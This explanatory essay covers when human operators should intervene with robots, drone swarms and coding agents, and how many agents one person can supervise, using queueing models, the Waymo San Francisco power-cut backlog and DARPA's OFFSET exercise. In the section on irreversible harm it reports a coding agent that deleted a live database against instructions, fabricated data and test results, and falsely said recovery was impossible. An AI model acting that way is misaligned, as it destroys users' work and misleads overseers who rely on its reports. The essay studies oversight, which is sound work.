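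This is hard because, as Sycara explains, people recognise a group by what its members share, such as a common direction or speed, and a swarm changing from a circle into an S offers few such cues. The 2015 study found that displays could improve people's performance by showing the swarm's *consensus variables*, the quantities that the robots average with their neighbours in order to agree. In a formation, for example, each robot might subtract its assigned place from its actual position to estimate where the formation's centre should be. On a screen, those estimates would converge on a single point as the formation took shape, and most people could judge that more easily than whether forty dots were beginning to resemble an S.

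People in the experiment could practise the same kind of change repeatedly, but an operator who meets a particular fault once a year cannot learn its timing that way. Kolling and colleagues leave open under what conditions people can learn to time their commands well. They expect timing to matter especially when the operator chooses behaviours from a library, and think predictive displays would be particularly useful in that case.

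### An agent that may recover by itself

Waiting can also help with a single robot if it might recover on its own. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise one simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Participants didn't have to divide their attention among several robots, so the study is relevant to when an operator should step in, but not to how many agents one person can handle.

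Each person watched recordings of the robot in four tunnel systems. They could step in once per system by placing a point for the robot to travel to, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the 5 with substantial experience, who waited until closer to when the robot was actually stuck. One experienced participant felt in hindsight that waiting even longer might have been better, because the robot seemed about to correct itself.

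The robot covered significantly more ground after help from the two more experienced groups than it did alone, but not after help from novices. The novices were still about as confident as the most experienced group, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, although only 19 of the 27 people gave usable ratings.

In one tunnel system, the robot did better alone than with people's help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer a robot that asks for help, but this one had no reason to ask.

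Waiting may not have caused the better results. The experienced people also gave better orders, pointing the robot away from trouble, whereas in one system the others sent it into a narrow tunnel. The limit of one intervention also made stepping in early unusually risky, since anyone who did so could not help again later. The differences are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the most experienced group had only five people and the analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as independent. The safest conclusion is that people who know a robot wait longer before stepping in.

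How long an operator should wait before helping a stuck robot depends on how often stuck robots free themselves. Suppose helping takes 30 seconds, and 60% of stuck robots free themselves within 15 seconds. If the operator helps at once, both the robot and the operator lose 30 seconds. If the operator waits 15 seconds, the robot loses at most 27 seconds on average (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 45), and the operator spends an average of 12. If only 20% free themselves, the robot can lose up to 39 seconds on average, and waiting makes sense only if the operator has more useful work to do. The wait also depends on the deadline. If the robot will slide into a shaft in 40 seconds, waiting 15 leaves the operator only 25, which is too little time to help.

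#### When one error leads to another

Waiting to step in is riskier when an agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result can then make its next diagnosis wrong too. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who decides when to take over from such an agent, how carefully to check its work, and when to hand the project back.

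They describe the errors with a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

error rate = baseline + the fading effects of past errors

For example, suppose an agent makes one error an hour when nothing has gone wrong lately. Each error adds two an hour to that rate, and this increase halves every ten minutes. Just after an error, the rate is three an hour. It falls to two after ten minutes and 1.5 after twenty. But if a second error occurs at the ten-minute mark, the rate jumps to four. Two projects of equal quality can therefore call for different decisions if one has just had a run of errors.

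Yan and colleagues analysed records of coding agents to check whether errors cluster. Including past errors improved their forecasts for 78 sessions they had set aside, which contained 52 errors, and in a benchmark with 9,017 decisions. They call the analyses exploratory, and the error labels in the coding sessions are provisional. Errors can also cluster because some stretches of work are harder than others. If that explains much of the pattern, checking the agent after one error will do less to prevent the next than it does in the model.

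In the model, the supervisor either directs the work with the agent's assistance or leaves the agent to run alone. Directing allows careful checking, which weakens the effect of past errors, but the model assigns it a higher cost and adds a cost for each handover. Yan and colleagues trained a program by trial and error in simulation to make the supervisor's decisions, using a score that combines the project's quality with its costs and risks. In an example run, the program took over more readily after errors and handed back control more readily the longer a quiet period lasted.

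When the agent started in control, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for never taking over. When the supervisor started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never handing over. The program's choices depended heavily on how strongly errors led to further errors. In runs that began with the agent in control, the supervisor held control for 0.9% of the time when this effect was half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times normal strength. Raising the fixed cost of the supervisor's time from 75% to 125% of its normal value cut the supervisor's share of time in control from 76.0% to 13.7%, even though the agent was no safer.

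The model's most doubtful assumption is that the supervisor sees each error promptly. Operators often don't, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that errors could build up before anyone reacts, which may make steady supervision more valuable than taking over after errors. The model also covers only one project, so the supervisor is never busy with another agent.

In the model, the supervisor sets the rate at which takeovers happen, but their exact timing is random. If a takeover takes five minutes on average, the chance that it happens within the first minute is 1 − e^(−1/5), or about 18%. The model therefore doesn't represent an emergency stop. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which they leave outside the model.

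### Harm that nobody can undo

Waiting to see whether an agent corrects itself uses up the time left to intervene, and it gains nothing if the agent's next action is to delete a database. Yan and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier fabricated data and test results, and afterwards it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An operator who is unsure should pause the agent first.

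The decision is harder when a swarm is heading for irreversible harm, because an immediate order may take effect too late. The swarm that needed 60 seconds to settle after an immediate command needed only 45 in total if the operator first waited 10. If it will reach an airport in 50 seconds, turning it at once fails and turning it after 10 seconds succeeds. But relying on that calculation would be risky, because a six-second error in the prediction could put the drones over the runway.

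The operator needs a different kind of command for this, one that each drone can carry out without agreeing with its neighbours. If every drone can stop and hover within five seconds, the operator should order that immediately. Stopping may disrupt the formation, but once the drones have safely stopped, the operator can wait for the right moment to send the next heading.

### What the interface should show

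An operator deciding whether to act or wait needs to know how long they can wait. The interface should therefore count down to the last moment when an order can be sent in time to prevent the harm. A countdown to the harm itself would be misleading because it includes time the operator cannot use. Suppose a screen shows a swarm two minutes from an airport, signals take 10 seconds each way, and the drones need 30 seconds to turn. The picture is already 10 seconds old and an order will take another 10 to arrive, so the operator has 70 seconds left to send it. The stop command should have its own, longer countdown, since stopping takes less time than turning.

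The operator also has to know what acting now would achieve, compared with acting a little later. For the settling swarm, the display could show side by side that the predicted finishing time is 60 seconds if the command goes out now and 45 seconds if it goes out in 10 seconds. The software would have to predict how the swarm would respond to an unsent command, so extending each robot's present course, as the display in Walker and colleagues' experiment did, is not enough. Such predictions will sometimes be wrong, so the display should give a range instead of a single figure. For a stuck robot, it would be more useful to show how often and how quickly robots in similar trouble have freed themselves, and for a coding agent, how many errors it has made recently.

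The display should show whether the last command has taken effect, for example by reporting that all forty robots have received the heading and thirty-one are now following it. "Sent" is not enough when signals take 10 seconds to arrive and the swarm takes another 30 to respond. An operator who sees nothing happen may reasonably assume that the order was lost and repeat it, which would restart the robots' averaging. Even with the delay, people in the experiment often gave the order to keep spacing before they could have seen the effect of their last heading.

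The software could go further and refuse new headings until the swarm has settled. That would protect the swarm from an impatient operator, but it would also block urgent corrections and depend entirely on the software correctly detecting when the swarm has settled. It is safer to warn the operator that a new order will interrupt the last one. The stop command should work at any time, without a warning.

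## How many agents can one operator supervise in time?

A countdown to the last useful order helps only if the operator is free before it runs out. An operator with more agents is less likely to be free, so companies and researchers often describe supervision with a ratio, such as ten agents to one person. Whether help arrives in time also depends on how often the agents need help, how long each case takes, and how long a case can wait, so the ratio alone is a poor guide.

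An operator with more agents can have less work if each agent needs help less often. Suppose one operator supervises forty coding agents that each need two minutes of help once in an eight-hour day, while another supervises ten drones that each need two minutes of help every half hour. The first operator spends 80 minutes a day helping agents, and the second spends 320.

### Waiting for one operator

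Even an operator with time to spare can keep agents waiting, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long they wait. In its simplest model, requests arrive at random and independently of one another, most cases are short but a few are long, and the operator takes them in order of arrival. If u is the fraction of time the operator is busy and s is the average length of a case, then

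mean wait = s × u / (1 − u)

share of cases that wait longer than t = u × e^(−(1 − u)t/s)

On average, the ten drones send ten requests every 30 minutes, which take 20 minutes to handle. So u is two-thirds, just under the 70% limit on busyness that Cummings and Mitchell drew from earlier studies. The mean wait is four minutes, but 29% of requests wait more than five, so if requests can wait only five minutes, an operator who isn't overworked will still reach more than a quarter of them too late.

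With fourteen drones, the mean wait rises to 28 minutes, and 79% of cases wait more than five minutes. The four extra drones make the average wait seven times as long because they cut the operator's spare time for working through a backlog from a third of the day to a fifteenth. The fan-out formula, which does not account for overlapping requests, would allow about fifteen drones. In this model, fifteen would leave the operator no spare time, and the queue would keep growing.

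The forty coding agents, by contrast, wait 24 seconds on average, and only 2% of their cases wait more than five minutes.

These formulas assume that requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many agents are already waiting. That is too pessimistic for a robot stuck behind a rock, which can't get stuck again until someone frees it. The next table compares the steady rate with a version in which each agent works for an average of 30 minutes after receiving help, then asks again and stops working until the operator responds.

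| Agents | Mean wait, steady requests | Over 5 minutes | Mean wait, waiting agents stay quiet | Over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 minutes | 29% | 1.9 minutes | 14% |
| 14 | 28 minutes | 79% | 3.9 minutes | 31% |

The shorter waits are the better estimate for agents that stop and wait for help. The longer waits may be more accurate for drones that stay in the air, since a drone can develop a second problem before the operator answers the first. Under the shorter estimate, each of fourteen agents loses about a sixth of its time waiting for or receiving help, and the operator keeps up only because agents aren't working during that time.

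Some of the waiting occurs because a few long cases hold up everything behind them. If every case took exactly two minutes, the steady-request waits would halve, to 2 minutes with ten drones and 14 minutes with fourteen. An operation with several staff could get some of this benefit by passing long cases to a specialist.

All of these figures depend on agents getting into trouble independently, but a gust of wind can hit ten drones together. If all ten ask for help at once, the last waits 18 minutes, even if the operator was idle beforehand.

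### What a driverless-taxi ratio leaves out

The taxi company Waymo publishes some of the few staffing figures for a large fleet in daily service. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. The number of vehicles on the road per person is lower because some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

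Those 70 people answer questions that the cars send rather than watching the cars, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. The ratio therefore describes how many cars one person can answer, not how many one person can monitor. If the software makes a mistake and doesn't detect it, the car sends no question.

The ratio is also consistent with very different workloads. Waymo's cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each staff hour covers about 34 rides. If staff spent half their time on requests that took a minute each, there would be a request on nearly every ride. If they spent a twentieth of their time on requests that took 20 seconds each, there would be a request on about one ride in four. Staff could handle a much larger rise in requests in the second case.

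To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know how often the cars send requests for help. US Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo, Tesla and five other driverless-vehicle developers this question in an investigation that began in February 2026. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Most of the companies disclosed their average one-way signal delays, which ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for its staff abroad, who make up half the total. Such delays matter if a person steers remotely, as Tesla's staff can at up to 10 miles per hour. If a car has stopped and needs an answer from staff, a quarter of a second is trivial compared with waiting several minutes for someone to become free.

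A quick answer can also be wrong, and measuring response time alone would count it as a success. According to Senator Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all given assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

### The San Francisco power cut

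On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and added to congestion.

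According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo representative told city supervisors that the cars handled the early part of the power cut without much difficulty, but that as they met more dark junctions toward evening, their requests overloaded the system.

A staffing level that works well can fail within minutes if requests increase. In a hypothetical example, twenty people who take 30 seconds per check can answer 40 requests a minute. If cars send 30 a minute, hardly any of them wait. The same number of cars on the road could also send 60 a minute. The backlog would then grow by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a car joining the queue would wait five minutes.

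City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, as reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The full effect may have been larger, since San Francisco told the state regulator that its records were not comprehensive.

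Calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews also backed up. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case the crew waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from cars. People who already knew a road was blocked could not reach anyone able to move the car.

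Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the cars' behaviour while they waited also caused much of the disruption. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that it matters whether a car awaiting help keeps moving safely, reaches a safe stopping place or simply pauses. Pausing is a poor default when the car is in the middle of a junction.

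Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example with twenty staff, this would help as much as hiring more people, and it would take effect across the fleet at once. But the company introduced the checks out of caution, and removing some of them means the cars make more of those decisions alone. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

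Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of waiting times with four simulated aircraft, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the illustrative case, answering 60 requests a minute would take 30 people instead of 20. The extra ten would have little to do on an ordinary day, so a company would be paying them mainly to be available in an emergency.

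Waymo also paused its service as the power cut continued and directed cars to pull over and park. This removes agents from the queue without an operator handling their requests. It works best early, before cars have stopped in places where they can't easily pull over.

### Sharing a group among several operators

Many Waymo staff share one fleet, which is more efficient than giving each person their own cars because when one operator is dealing with a long case, another can take the next request. Researchers at NASA and elsewhere call this arrangement *m:N* operation, where m operators share N aircraft.

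The benefit is large when requests are independent. The next table keeps the ratio at ten agents per operator. As before, each agent sends a request every 30 minutes, and each request takes an operator two minutes.

| Operators | Agents | Mean wait | Over 5 minutes | Last agent's wait if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.0 minutes | 29% | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 20 | 1.6 minutes | 10% | 18 minutes |
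| 5 | 50 | 0.4 minutes | 0.5% | 18 minutes |

On ordinary days, five operators who share fifty agents answer almost every request promptly. In a surge, they do no better than one operator with ten agents, because all five are too busy to help each other. A company could therefore record excellent response times for years and still have no evidence that it could handle a surge caused by a power cut.

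The calculation also assumes that any operator can help any agent equally quickly. An operator who takes over an unfamiliar drone first has to learn what it was doing. If that raised the time per case from two minutes to three, cases would arrive, on average, as fast as the two operators in the table could handle them, and the queue would keep growing. Sharing probably works better for brief, self-contained questions, such as whether a junction is clear, than for problems that depend on what happened over the previous hour.

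### One commander and a hundred vehicles

US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, let one person fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Each waiver covers a particular kind of operation. A pilot with a waiver for a light show, in which hundreds of drones follow programmed paths, has not shown that they could redirect those drones one by one.

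Military researchers have gone further with vehicles that choose their own routes. In November 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final field exercise of its OFFSET programme at a mock town on an army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two people who took turns as commander. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

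The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a three-dimensional model of the town, which they could turn and enlarge. Vehicles working on the same task had the same colour. Pointing at a vehicle showed its battery level, radio link and current task. Panels at the commander's sides listed running tasks and known hazards, and a synthetic voice announced task failures.

The commander mostly called plays. This meant starting each phase of a plan the team had prepared, or ordering a task such as surveying a building and letting the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. Ground and air vehicles planned their own routes, and drones flew home when they finished. When vehicles blocked one another, they first tried to clear the blockage themselves. The commander could nudge, stop or recall any that stayed stuck.

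#### How busy the commanders were

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and room noise. On their scale from 0 to 100, a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) reached that level, or roughly half an hour out of 17 hours.

IEEE Spectrum similarly described the result as control of more than 100 vehicles with overload only 3% of the time. But an average over many shifts can hide the minutes when an operator is overloaded. When important visitors came one day, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates reached overload during the 35 minutes the visitors were watching. The longest spell of overload in that shift came afterwards and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. During that time, the commander was trying to work out which vehicles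 were still active, which ones simulated enemies had disabled, and which needed new batteries.

The longest spell in the study, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day. Network failures had kept the real vehicles on the ground, and the commander was struggling to give orders to only 30 simulated ones. A limit on the number of vehicles would not have prevented this.

That shift also produced a rare record of a commander intervening under pressure. The team launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, and some of the older models began falling almost immediately. The commander's display was not receiving the drones' positions and status. The commander had to restore that data before ordering the older drones home, and the orders began about six minutes after launch. The estimated workload rose during this period, but a workload score does not measure whether orders come in time,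 and these came too late for the drones that had already fallen.

The two commanders' own comments describe similar problems. Both found that selecting individual vehicles raised their workload, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. They had to do this when they couldn't rely on the software's choices, for example when real and simulated drones were mixed and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. One commander said "we were flying blind" on another occasion, when the data on the display was at least half a minute old.

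#### What the result covers

The commanders had helped develop the system, had worked on it since 2017, and used the interface for several hours a week. The study therefore shows what experts can do with a familiar tool. New operators might become overloaded much sooner.

The workload scores are also uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for the visual part of the workload Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single aircraft. This is a serious gap because the operator's job is largely visual. The noise meter often failed, and they replaced its missing readings with random values from a range based on the good ones. Stress also appears to have raised some scores for physical effort.

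In the visitors' shift, the commander used 103 different vehicles over two hours, but some were simulated, and the commander did not face 100 real vehicles at once. Because of rain, four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

"One person" also describes only part of the staff. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another team's account of the programme, divides the human work into five roles. In that team, the swarm commander planned the mission and a separate operator worked with the swarm. A company that budgeted for one salary per hundred drones based on these exercises would be understaffed.

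Julie Adams, who led the analysis, qualified the paper's one-word answer. She told The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step toward the data that large delivery fleets would need, not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

#### Two commanders at once

On the last day, both commanders ran the swarm together, using 110 different vehicles. One took the west side of the area and the other took the east. The researchers measured only one commander's workload, which never reached overload, and that commander felt that sharing had made the job easier. The other felt busier than usual, because there was more talk in the room and it was necessary to work out which commander had caused something near the boundary.

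One shift is not enough evidence to tell whether sharing helps, but the two accounts are consistent with the arithmetic. A second person adds time for handling requests but also adds coordination work that a lone operator doesn't have. Dividing the town by area kept that work small until the end, when both commanders were sending vehicles to the same side and had to keep consulting each other.

### People with several coding agents

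According to Wang and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's study of Codex use found that users give tasks to several agents at once, follow each in its own thread, and step in to clarify, review or correct. An internal Anthropic study describes employees who handle competing requests from agents and build their own tools to sort them.

This evidence shows what people do, but the number of agents they run doesn't measure how well they supervise them. Still, people probably wouldn't build tools for sorting requests if the requests seldom arrived at the same time. Some programmers seem to routinely face queues like the one Waymo's staff faced during the power cut, though with milder consequences.

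It may also help explain why the developers who tested ParallelPilot ran only about three agents at a time. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes on average and then needs a three-minute review before it can continue. With three agents, the developer spends 62% of the time reviewing, and each agent waits about 1.6 minutes for a review to start. With six, the developer spends 93% of the time reviewing, and each agent waits about 6.4 minutes. Doubling the number of agents increases completed reviews by only half and leaves the developer almost no time to think about anything else. A developer who wants to keep all six is likely to shorten the reviews.

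Organisations can also adjust how readily agents refer cases to a person. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company whose customer-service agents follow rules for when to do this. The company can change the thresholds in those rules when it is short of staff. This keeps the queue under control, but it makes agents handle more of the doubtful cases alone just when nobody is free to check them. That is reasonable only where mistakes are easy to correct, as with a booking.

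### Making the ratios comparable

The published numbers measure different things. The OFFSET study measured workload in field conditions, but not the share of problems that the commander dealt with in time. Waymo has disclosed staff and vehicle numbers, and the city's hearings showed how the arrangement failed on one day, but the normal rate of requests remains unknown. Demonstrations are weaker evidence, because the organiser chooses the conditions and can leave out failed attempts. Chinese state media's figure of 96 drones under one operator is weaker still, because it is unverified. The figure would also be the same whether the operator pressed one button and watched the drones fly a prepared route or corrected dozens of them along the way.

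In a fair test, the testers could plant faults with known deadlines at a known average rate per agent. They would keep the display the same, unlike in the proposed comparison of displays, and add agents until the operator corrected fewer than 95% of the faults in time. The result would be the largest number of agents for which the operator still met the 95% standard. If an operator corrected 60 independent faults in a row in time, the testers could be about 95% confident that the operator meets that standard.

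The testers would also need to run a surge, in which one event causes trouble for every agent at once, and report it separately. Otherwise a good result on ordinary days would hide the kind of failure that happened in San Francisco. They should count everyone who keeps the agents running, including the people who change batteries and answer phones, and they should mark a quick but wrong answer as a failure.

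Companies with fleets in service could publish much of this without running an experiment. Waymo's data was detailed enough to count stoppages of two minutes or more, so the company can presumably work out how often cars request help, how long staff take to answer, and how the waits vary by hour. Planted faults would still be necessary, because mistakes that no car reported would not appear in its logs.

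Even with perfect data, the answer would depend on the deadline. If each agent needs two minutes of help every half hour and a case can wait five minutes, the steady-request formula allows four agents before more than 5% of cases wait too long. If a case can wait thirty minutes, it allows twelve. In a surge, when every agent needs help at once, the last of twelve agents waits 22 minutes, which is within the thirty-minute deadline. The last of four waits six minutes, which misses the five-minute deadline, so an operator who has to meet that deadline even in a surge should have only three agents.
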